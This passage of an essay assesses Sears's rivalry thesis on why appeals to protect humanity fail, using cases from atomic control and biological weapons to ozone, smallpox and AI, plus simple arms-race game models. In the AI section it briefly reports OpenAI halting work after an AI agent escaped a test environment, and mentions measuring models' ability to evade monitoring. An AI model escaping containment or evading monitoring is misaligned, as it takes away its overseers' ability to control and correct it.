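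Sears's nuclear episodes are connected in a similar way. Governments had to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons because the attempt to control atomic energy had failed, and the later campaign for prohibition faced arsenals that had grown since that failure. If the cases are grouped by subject, there are two partial successes (biological weapons and ozone), two failures (climate and biodiversity), one mixed result (nuclear weapons) and one unfinished case (AI). This record is less gloomy than the "recurrent failure" that Sears set out to explain.

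The count also depends on where one episode ends and the next begins. Dividing climate change into global warming and the climate emergency produces two failures. A critic could likewise divide superpower arms control into the 1963 test ban, the 1972 limits on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and count three successes. Sears could reply that campaigners rarely presented limits on missile defence as a matter of human survival, but that reply is weaker for the test ban, which followed years of public alarm about radioactive fallout.

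AI is the hardest episode to score because its outcome is not yet known. Statisticians call an observation "censored" when a study ends before the outcome occurs, and they usually avoid treating it as an outcome. A historian would have scored biological weapons as a failure in 1970, a success in 1975, and something in between in 1992, after Yeltsin's admission. Belfield lists AI among the issues on which the great powers had not agreed, which was a fair description in 2023 but not a final result.

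The evidence on AI also differs from one result to the next. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation" among the United States, the European Union and China, which describe the threat in similar terms but have institutions that handle it differently. AI might therefore score fairly well on acceptance and unevenly on measures, and nobody can yet say what has happened to the danger. Anyone who counts AI as a failure in evidence for the thesis, then cites the thesis to predict failure on AI, is using the same case twice. Ruzicka also asks whether a failed appeal can help a later one succeed, which would make an early failure on AI even less informative.

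### Sorting the episodes by rivalry

Even this small set of episodes allows a rough check of the thesis. The table below sorts them for illustration, and the sorting is not Sears's own. The first two rows group the episodes by whether US–Soviet or US–China rivalry was high for most of the period. The last two group the same episodes by whether the great powers disagreed about the issue itself when the decision was made.

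| Grouping | Partial successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rivalry high | Spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone, nuclear winter | Atomic energy, climate emergency | AI |
| General rivalry low or changing | None | Global warming, biodiversity, nuclear prohibition | None |
| Divided on the issue | None | Atomic energy, global warming, biodiversity, climate emergency | AI |
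| Agreed on the issue | Spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone, nuclear winter | Nuclear prohibition | None |

Excluding AI, appeals had at least partial success in four of the six episodes when general rivalry was high and in none of the three when it was low or changing, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts.

A defender of Sears can dispute how the episodes are sorted. The ban on biological weapons could move to the second row, because diplomats negotiated it as détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension, was getting under way. Atomic energy could move too, because the United States and the Soviet Union were allies for most of 1942–1946. But the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons spanned the Cuban missile crisis, and the nuclear winter debate began in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so those two episodes belong in the first row. Moving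 biological weapons and atomic energy would leave three successes in four episodes in the first row and one in five in the second, which still counts against Sears.

His first variable gives him a better defence because it concerns the stability of the balance of power, not the intensity of rivalry. From about 1960 to the mid-1980s the superpowers were hostile, but neither was close to displacing the other, and nearly all the progress on the four partial successes dates from those years. The balance was shifting in 1946, collapsed around 1990 and is shifting again now, and each of those periods produced failures. The 1990s and 2000s fit less well, since the United States had no close rival and efforts to protect biodiversity still fell short. Many Americans in the late 1970s also would not have called the balance stable, because they feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead.

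The stability of the balance of power still distinguishes the successes from the failures in these episodes better than rivalry does. This leads to a different thesis, that hostile great powers can cooperate fairly well as long as neither expects the other to overtake it.

The last two rows of the table fit the original thesis much more closely, but the fit is nearly automatic. All four partial successes involved issues on which the great powers agreed, and four of the five failures involved issues on which they were divided. Agreement at the moment of decision is most of what made these episodes successes. Classifying the episodes at an earlier date gives a different result. Until March 1971 the Soviet Union refused to consider a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, so a historian writing in 1970 would have classified that issue as divided.

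Nuclear prohibition is the exception. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but they did share a consensus on keeping their own. Sears could answer that he means a consensus to act against the danger. The case would then belong with the other failures, and the last two rows would match the outcomes perfectly, but only because they would restate those outcomes.

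To avoid circular reasoning, a historian would have to use documents that predate the negotiations to judge how divided the great powers were. Ideally, whoever makes this judgment wouldn't know how the episode ended.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

In political science, selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in the way that needs explaining. Ruzicka draws on Barbara Geddes's standard warning that a researcher who studies only cases that ended the same way can't tell whether the supposed cause was also present in cases that ended differently.

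A historian who studies only failed campaigns against dangers to humanity may well blame great-power rivalry even if it made no difference. If thirty campaigns took place during periods of rivalry and ten in calmer times, and half of each group failed, the failure rate would be the same with or without rivalry, but fifteen of the twenty failures would have happened during rivalry. This risk is real because rivalry has been the normal condition since 1945. It covers about seven in ten of the years since then, if one counts 1946 to 1989 and the years since 2014.

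Sears avoided the crude version of this mistake, since his ten episodes include partial successes, one of which is a main case. But his definition still filters the cases in a less obvious way. It requires a credible warning of a threat to humanity, so it leaves out dangers that governments dealt with quietly. He also considered only threats of human origin.

Both limits exclude smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly a global campaign to eradicate the disease. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson ran the intensified campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States contributed money and staff, and the last naturally occurring case appeared in Somalia in 1977. All this happened during the Cold War and,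 according to Ken Alibek, while Soviet laboratories were developing smallpox as a weapon.

Sears had principled reasons to leave smallpox out of the cases. It was a natural disease that did not threaten to end civilisation, and no great power openly relied on it for defence. Smallpox therefore doesn't refute the rivalry thesis, but it counts against premise 6, the assumption that humanity-level framing is the route to safety. The eradication campaign ran as a public health programme, with vaccination targets and case reports, and its organisers didn't have to persuade anyone that the species was at stake.

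The World Health Organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with strong American support, and retreated from that goal in 1969. Smallpox eradication succeeded under the same superpower rivalry. Smallpox had no animal carriers and its vaccine survived tropical heat, whereas mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT. Some of the failures Sears counts may likewise owe more to the difficulty of the problem than to politics. A count of successes and failures gives equal weight to replacing fossil fuels and replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, though the first is a far larger task.

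### The neglect of failed securitizations

Sears's focus on failure looks more reasonable given how little his field had studied it. Ruzicka, who co-wrote *‘Securitization’ revisited*, found that securitization scholars had studied almost nothing but successes. The theory's founders had encouraged this, writing in 1998 that their kind of analysis focused mainly on successful instances because those show what "security" currently means. Ruzicka answers that a rejected appeal also reveals something about that meaning, since the people who reject it must have reasons.

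Ruzicka suspects that the habit has also misled scholars about how powerful security language is. Scholars who collect examples of leaders gaining power by invoking security may come to believe that such appeals nearly always work. This would be a case of the frequency illusion, the tendency to think that memorable or newly learned things are more common than they are. Ruzicka counters that appeals to security have been failing for decades on nuclear weapons and climate change. Uchaev and Kvartalnov similarly blame the weakness of existing explanations partly on the neglect of unsuccessful cases.

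So a dissertation about failure filled a real gap. That is a good reason to choose the subject, but it doesn't settle whether Sears's comparisons support his conclusion. Studying failures can correct the balance of a whole literature, but any single study still needs cases that differ in the supposed cause and are otherwise similar.

Ruzicka also gives four reasons why an appeal may fail, alone or in combination. The speaker may not know how to talk about security in a given setting, or may lack authority with the audience. The supposed threat may be hard to present as a threat, or the audience may refuse to accept the claim. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example, many Liberians disbelieved their government's warnings because they deeply distrusted it.

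Great-power rivalry isn't among the four, though it could cause an audience's refusal. The campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons fits the problem of authority at least as well, because its sponsors were mostly smaller states and voluntary organisations with little influence over the nuclear powers. Attributing that failure to rivalry would require showing that a campaign with the same sponsors would have done better if the great powers had been friendly. The joint boycott of 2017 suggests that it would have done no better.

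Sears's set has a matching gap on the national side, because all ten episodes begin with an appeal on behalf of humanity. Judging how strongly rivalry favours the national framing also requires occasions when that framing could have prevailed and didn't. Ruzicka offers a possible case from 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during its air campaign against Serbia, and the swift securitization one might have expected did not follow. If such episodes are common, the national framing prevails far less reliably than premise 4 implies, but nobody has systematically counted them.

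## The role of scientists, campaigners and companies

All ten of Sears's episodes begin with a warning, often from people outside government. Chemists warned about the ozone layer and atmospheric scientists about nuclear winter. Doctors, lawyers and engineers drafted a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons when no nuclear-armed government would negotiate one. Under Premise 1 of the rivalry thesis, the great powers make the decision, so they are both the main speakers and the main audience. The objection is that the thesis therefore leaves out the people who give the warnings and supply the evidence, even when they change a leader's mind.

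In the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears bases premise 1 on the claim that no world body can "speak" and "do security" for humanity. Speaking and doing security are different jobs, since closing a weapons plant takes a government's power, but anyone with enough credibility can give a warning. Dalaqua (2011) points out in *Securing our Survival (SOS)* that Buzan and Wæver never limited the speaker's role to states, and described non-state actors as the most common speakers on environmental threats.

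Sears has a good reply, which is that his second variable is the power of domestic securitizing actors over "state audiences". That part of the theory therefore treats scientists and campaigners as speakers and governments as their audience. But the restriction to domestic actors still leaves gaps. A physicist in California may influence a general secretary in Moscow. A small state can submit a proposal to the United Nations, which no campaign group has the right to do. And a company that owns a dangerous technology can make it safer or more dangerous without persuading any government.

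A clear case of non-state actors bringing about an outcome that great powers opposed would show that premise 1 is sometimes false. Historians are more likely to find that experts changed what a great power wanted, and that the great power then acted. Premise 1 would still hold in that case, because the great power made the decision, but rivalry would explain less of it. To establish either result, a historian has to know what the government wanted before the experts became involved.

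### How arms control reached Moscow

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims and whom governments consult. Peter Haas popularised the term in a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* used the idea to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept nuclear arms control.

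Adler started from the fact that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders had no experience of such a war, so they depended on theories. In the 1950s a small group of American strategists, economists and physicists supplied one. Many of them worked at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, a research institute that relied heavily on Air Force money. They argued that the main danger was the temptation to strike first. If each side could still destroy the other after absorbing an attack, neither would gain by starting a war.

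This theory implied, oddly, that defending cities could be dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a shield that stops 95 per cent of incoming missiles. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless, because 50 missiles get through. But if the side with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, only five of the remaining 100 get through. The shield makes a first strike more tempting, so the rival builds more missiles.

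Adler traced how this idea moved from academic discussion into policy. The Kennedy administration gave several members of the group government posts, and American officials began to argue for limits on missile defence. Soviet scientists learned of the idea through official talks and the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. In Adler's account, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences turned the theory into law.

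The Soviet government at first opposed limits on missile defences. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told Premier Alexei Kosygin that such defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin answered angrily that defending one's country was moral. Five years later his government reversed its position, as the experts had urged, and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The experts may not have caused the reversal, though. In August 1969 the US Senate preserved a missile defence system by a single vote, which gave Soviet leaders a clear reason to end a competition they might lose. The timing fits the explanation that the theory persuaded them, but it also fits the explanation that the theory gave them a respectable way to do what they already wanted.

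The members of Adler's group were also hardly outsiders, since the government paid many of them and later employed some. They promised to make the United States safer through stable deterrence and didn't ask anyone to put humanity ahead of the nation. Sears's second variable covers most of this story, but not the part played by scientists who took the idea abroad.

Nuclear experts may not form a single community either. Dalaqua's article *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (2013), based on the earlier thesis, refers instead to several "epistemic groups", because these experts give governments competing advice. Many scientists support disarmament, while others want bigger budgets to keep nuclear arsenals safe and reliable. Missile defence divided even the founders of the theory. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND did much to establish the idea of a secure retaliatory force, testified in favour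 of the American system. When experts disagree, a government can choose the ones whose advice suits it, so their influence may be smaller than it looks.

### Nuclear winter

The nuclear winter scientists are a better test, because their warning concerned everyone and neither superpower had asked for it. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight after a nuclear war. Five Americans, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then modelled the effect. In *Science* in December 1983, they estimated that a large war could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet modeller, reached similar conclusions, and in the autumn of 1983 scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the results over a satellite link.

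If the models were right, a country that launched a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation might still starve. This undercut the idea of a winnable nuclear war more directly than appeals to conscience did, because it meant that the attacker's own weapons would endanger its population.

The scientists' warnings about nuclear winter probably had little effect on Ronald Reagan. He cited them in a 1985 newspaper interview and compared the danger to a volcanic eruption that had once left the world without a summer. But he had already said in April 1982, about eighteen months before Sagan publicised the findings, that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. The Pentagon's March 1985 report on nuclear winter treated it as another reason to continue existing policy, including Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The administration thus absorbed the scientists' warning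 into national securitization without changing its policy.

Mikhail Gorbachev gave the scientists more credit. In an interview in 2000, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. This direct testimony from the leader of a great power supports the objection, but he gave it fifteen years later and had an interest in how history would judge him. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave him further evidence of how radiation spreads. By the time he and Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, newer models had predicted a much milder cooling, which some scientists called "nuclear autumn".

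The evidence of influence is firmer in a dispute over nuclear testing. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it couldn't verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists were running instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A private group had helped to overcome the Soviet government's decades of resistance to foreign monitoring on its territory.

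The same scientists failed to move their own government, which went on testing until 1992. Matthew Evangelista's explanation, in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, is that few outsiders could reach the leader in the centralised Soviet system, but one who did could change policy quickly. In the United States almost anyone could get a hearing, but opponents could block the changes they sought. If Evangelista is right, the influence of experts depends heavily on how a government is organised. Sears's second variable is compatible with that, but it would have to include foreigners.

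### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The campaign to ban nuclear weapons comes closest to passing the test as stated, because it produced a treaty that every nuclear-armed great power opposed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that states had an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Governments offered no text, so experts from campaigning organisations wrote one. Dalaqua recounts that Costa Rica had the draft translated into the UN's official languages and circulated to member states in 1997. In 2007 Costa Rica and Malaysia had an updated version circulated, and campaigners launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

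Campaigners needed these small states because they had little access themselves. At meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty they got one three-hour session, which they usually filled with prepared speeches, leaving no time for questions. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, their only chance to address delegates in an official session was a statement on International Women's Day. Even so, by 2010 twenty-eight countries were calling attention to the proposed convention at the main review conference. In 2013 Dalaqua still saw no sign that serious negotiations would begin soon.

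Four years later, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its supporters succeeded by bypassing the Conference on Disarmament, where any nuclear power can block consensus, and turning to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote. They also settled for a shorter treaty that nuclear-armed states could join later. The United States urged its NATO allies to vote against the negotiations and stay away from them, but the treaty came into force in January 2021.

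Campaigners and small states prevailed over the great powers if the outcome in question is the existence of a treaty, but they have done very little to change the danger itself. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty doesn't bind the owner of any of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Sears defines failure in terms of the danger, and by that standard premise 1 easily holds. Dalaqua draws a similar distinction, crediting security language with giving campaigners "a loud voice" while doubting that any theory can measure their effect on decisions about weapons.

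Supporters of the treaty can reply that stigma takes time, and point to the campaign against landmines, on which ICAN modelled itself. That campaign produced a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. The ban had these effects against the wishes of several great powers, though landmines don't threaten humanity's survival and so fall outside Sears's subject.

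The comparison suggests a limit to premise 1. Smaller countries owned many of the mines and had most of the minefields, so they could remove much of the danger themselves. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of all nuclear warheads, and nobody else can dismantle them. Great powers decide the outcome when they own the source of the danger. But rivalry can weaken the mine ban too. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave it.

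### Who speaks for humanity about AI

It is easier to show who warns about AI than whether anyone heeds the warnings. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined twenty-five texts from American officials, technical experts and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

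"Security" was the most frequent of the main codes, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. The differences between documents matter more than these totals. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up about 11 per cent of all codes and "regulation" about 3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up under 2 per cent and "regulation" about 20 per cent. The researchers found 696 references to China in the commission's report.

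Most of the scientific texts named humanity as the thing in danger. They included three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, and a one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Security bodies more often named a rival as the threat. However, the study's technical texts also included Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which casts China as the threat, and Project 2025, a conservative policy programme. Two of the twenty-five texts didn't treat AI as a security matter at all.

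These results support the first half of the objection, that people outside government do much of the speaking for humanity. They should be read with caution, because the researchers chose the texts by hand and a long report adds far more to the totals than a single sentence does. The sample includes no Chinese government texts, so it can't show whether Chinese officials talk in the same way. The study also treats the International Dialogues as the work of American organisations, although leading Chinese scientists took part. Their participation is what matters most about the meetings to a critic of Sears, because it makes them more like the Pugwash conferences than a domestic lobby.

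The study doesn't show that any of these texts changed a decision. It also has no separate category for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

### Companies that own the technology

The physicists who campaigned for international control of atomic energy after 1945 didn't own the bomb, and their campaign failed. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and can delay training, restrict access or improve security without first asking a great power. The limit that nuclear weapons and landmines suggest for premise 1 should therefore apply to them.

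On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is an almost pure example of humanity securitization by people who sell the technology they describe as a threat.

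They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

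Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, answered within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone makes a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure the second, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and learns from feedback.

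*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A cap on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He proposed also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

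The exchange shows two competitors giving each other useful information to address a danger they share. Both companies have also accepted delays. Constantin relays OpenAI's statement that it halted work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait fourteen days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These are real measures, which the companies announced as their own decisions, but they are short and reversible.

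Such restraint may not go far. OpenAI's proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* notes that OpenAI had earlier called for slowing development when needed while also aiming to build an automated AI researcher. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have led lobbying through a political group that favours industry-friendly AI policy and whose biggest donor is Brockman. A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it. A limit could also protect today's leading companies from competitors that are catching up.

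Competition between companies produces much the same problem as rivalry between states. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, which is premise 4 with companies in place of great powers. Unlike great powers, however, companies operate under governments that can make rules for all of them, at least within one country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for such rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include required risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

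That request is a considerable concession to Sears. A company can restrain only itself, and American competition law may make it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese ones free to continue. The proposals are too recent for anyone to know whether companies could keep to a limit that a great power opposed. The test would be whether a company could refuse to build a more capable model that a government wanted for its own security.

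## Realist explanations and the failure to control atomic energy

Realists would expect a government that badly wanted a more capable model to get it, whatever the company or the government itself had said about humanity's future. In their view, states refuse restraint for reasons that don't depend on how anyone describes the danger. If so, those reasons also produce the national framing, and the contest between narratives in premise 2 has little effect on the outcome.

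One reason states keep weapons is their military value, which explains why Nixon kept chemical weapons when he gave up biological ones. Another is fear that a rival will cheat on an agreement and gain a lead before anyone notices. Realists also stress relative gains, meaning what one state gains compared with its rival. Suppose a treaty would save one country $10 billion and its rival $30 billion. Both would be richer, but the first country might still refuse, because the rival could spend the extra $20 billion on other weapons. Joseph Grieco made this argument influential in 1988, against scholars who thought that states would cooperate whenever both sides gained.

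Sears and the realists agree that rivalry matters, but disagree about whether a better argument or a leader with different beliefs could change the outcome while the rivalry and the weapons stayed the same.

### A game between two states

A simple game illustrates the disagreement. Two hostile states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a powerful new weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that builds alone gets 4, because it can coerce its rival, which gets 0. If both build, the weapons cancel out and each gets 1. If either state builds, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 10. The table shows one state's average payoffs, which are the same for its rival.

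| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | −10q |
| **State builds** | 4 − 10q | 1 − 10q |

If the rival builds, the danger exists anyway, so the state does better by building too. If the rival holds back, building is better only when 4 − 10q exceeds 3, that is, when q is below 0.1. Below that value, each state does better by building, regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

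When q, the risk of catastrophe, is above 0.1, mutual restraint is also stable, because neither state gains by being the first to build. Mutual building remains stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Let p be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. The expected value of holding back is then 3p − 10q(1 − p) and that of building is 3p + 1 − 10q, so holding back is better when p × q is greater than 0.1. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent will hold back only if the rival seems more likely than not to do the same, while one who puts it at 5 per cent will build even if the rival is certain to hold back.

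Securitization theory is mostly about q, the believed risk, because a campaign that presents a weapon as a threat to humanity is meant to raise leaders' estimates of the danger. Realism is mostly about p, the level of trust, and the payoffs. Since p and q multiply, a change in one may have no visible effect until the other changes. If a campaign raises the believed risk from 5 to 15 per cent while trust stays at 50 per cent, both states still build, and a historian may conclude that the campaign achieved nothing. Yet at 15 per cent, an inspection system that raised trust above two-thirds would have been enough to stop both from building, which no inspection system could have done at 5 per cent.

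Both leaders also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 30 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the second will build, and the first, knowing this, will build too. Rendall describes roughly this situation in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, with Truman half persuaded and Stalin not at all.

Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder. Suppose each state's payoff rises by half a point for every point it leads its rival by, and falls by the same amount for every point it trails by. The payoff from building alone is now 6 − 10q, and pq has to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.1. The catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so it doesn't change the lead, and a government that cared only about its lead would ignore the danger, however large.

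Even Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern realist, gave fear of nuclear weapons a growing role in explaining peace. According to E-International Relations, he first explained war and peace by the absence of any authority above states, later added the balance between two superpowers, and by 1981 thought nuclear fear did more than either to keep the peace.

The result depends especially on the assumption that a second builder adds no further risk. If each weapons programme carries an independent 20 per cent risk, two programmes carry a 36 per cent risk. A state whose rival is building then gets −2 by holding back and −2.6 by joining in, so it should hold back even if its rival does not. Work on a pathogen that might escape from any laboratory is closer to this version, and rivalry gives a state much less reason to copy its rival there. Atomic bombs in 1946 were closer to the first version,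 since most people feared deliberate use more than accidents.

### When inspectors help an attacker

The game is played only once, but real arms races last for years, and a state caught building weapons can lose whatever an agreement gave it. States can therefore agree to limit weapons even if nobody fears a catastrophe, provided each can see what the other is doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual realist explanation, can't fully explain why states reject arms control, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can admit foreign inspectors.

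Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see too much. A team checking a base for banned missiles also learns where the base is weakly defended. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the other side would rather use the information to attack or to win the arms race. They call the conflict between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

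An invented example shows how the requirements can clash. A state's secret weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. Success is worth 100 to the state and a year's work costs 2, so a year of cheating gains it 8 on average. The agreement is worth 20 to the state, which loses that if inspectors catch it or if the finished weapon reveals the cheating. To deter cheating, the chance of losing the agreement must therefore be at least 40 per cent a year. A finished weapon accounts for 10 percentage points, so inspectors must account for the other 30, which requires a one-in-three chance of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. If inspection endangers the inspected state once the chance of detection exceeds one in four, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

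This is a formal model of one state that might arm and another that watches it, though Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm. The model also implies that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, no matter how bitter their rivalry or how tempting the weapon. Neither Sears nor most realists would expect this result.

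The best historical evidence for the trade-off comes from between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships by treaty but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. The rivals were largely the same in each negotiation, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspectors partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run. The powers may also have wanted bombers more than battleships, but that wouldn't explain why British officials worried so much about what inspectors would find.

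The problem can arise without two great powers, as it did in Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspections. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

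Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian systems are often functionally the same and inspecting them would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware, and leave the rest of the technology alone. If they are right, two governments could fully accept that AI endangers humanity and still fail to agree on limits.

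### Warnings before Hiroshima

The realist objection should be strongest in the case of the attempt to control atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, their history of the attempt, that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The outcome therefore can't show whether Sears or the realists have the better explanation. The decisions along the way are better evidence, because the two accounts sometimes predict different ones.

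Sears's first case starts in 1942, when the United States was turning atomic research into a weapons programme. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first to warn leaders of an arms race. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control before the race started. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, his main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret.

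The same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, gave the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, a more practical argument. They wrote that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They recommended sharing the basic science and creating an international inspection body. By the middle of 1945, scientists working on the bomb were also warning the government.

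If rivalry defeats such warnings, these should have done comparatively well, since the United States and the Soviet Union were allies. Realists would expect a government to guard a decisive weapon from any state that might become an enemy, and the secrecy that prevailed supports their view. But Roosevelt shared the project with Britain and hid it from the Soviet Union, so he was already treating one ally as a more likely rival than the other. Sears could fairly say that rivalry had begun before the alliance ended. The distinction between the two allies became less clear in August 1946, when the US Congress passed a law that cut Britain off too.

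The timing of the Soviet decision also fits the realist explanation. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. No government had yet offered him a plan for international control. He was responding to a demonstration of what the weapon could do, and there is little sign that he first considered it a danger to humanity.

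### A plan to take the bomb out of national hands

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, at first hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. He took up a version of Bush's plan for staged international control in December 1945, after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. His change of mind fits realism well, because he cared more about the bomb's limited use in diplomacy than about its danger. At a conference in Moscow that month, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

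Byrnes also set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to decide what the United States should propose. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal drafted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was finished in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientific member.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Uranium for power stations and bombs comes from the same mines and passes through much the same plants, so an inspector would have to judge what the owners intended. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous step. Any government running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2025) describes the aim as ending national rivalry over the materials for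 bombs.

The consultants also planned for the possibility that international control would fail. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants of their own. In the game, this would reduce the payoff from building alone. The United States would hand over its materials and facilities in stages, and wouldn't stop its own atomic work before the authority existed.

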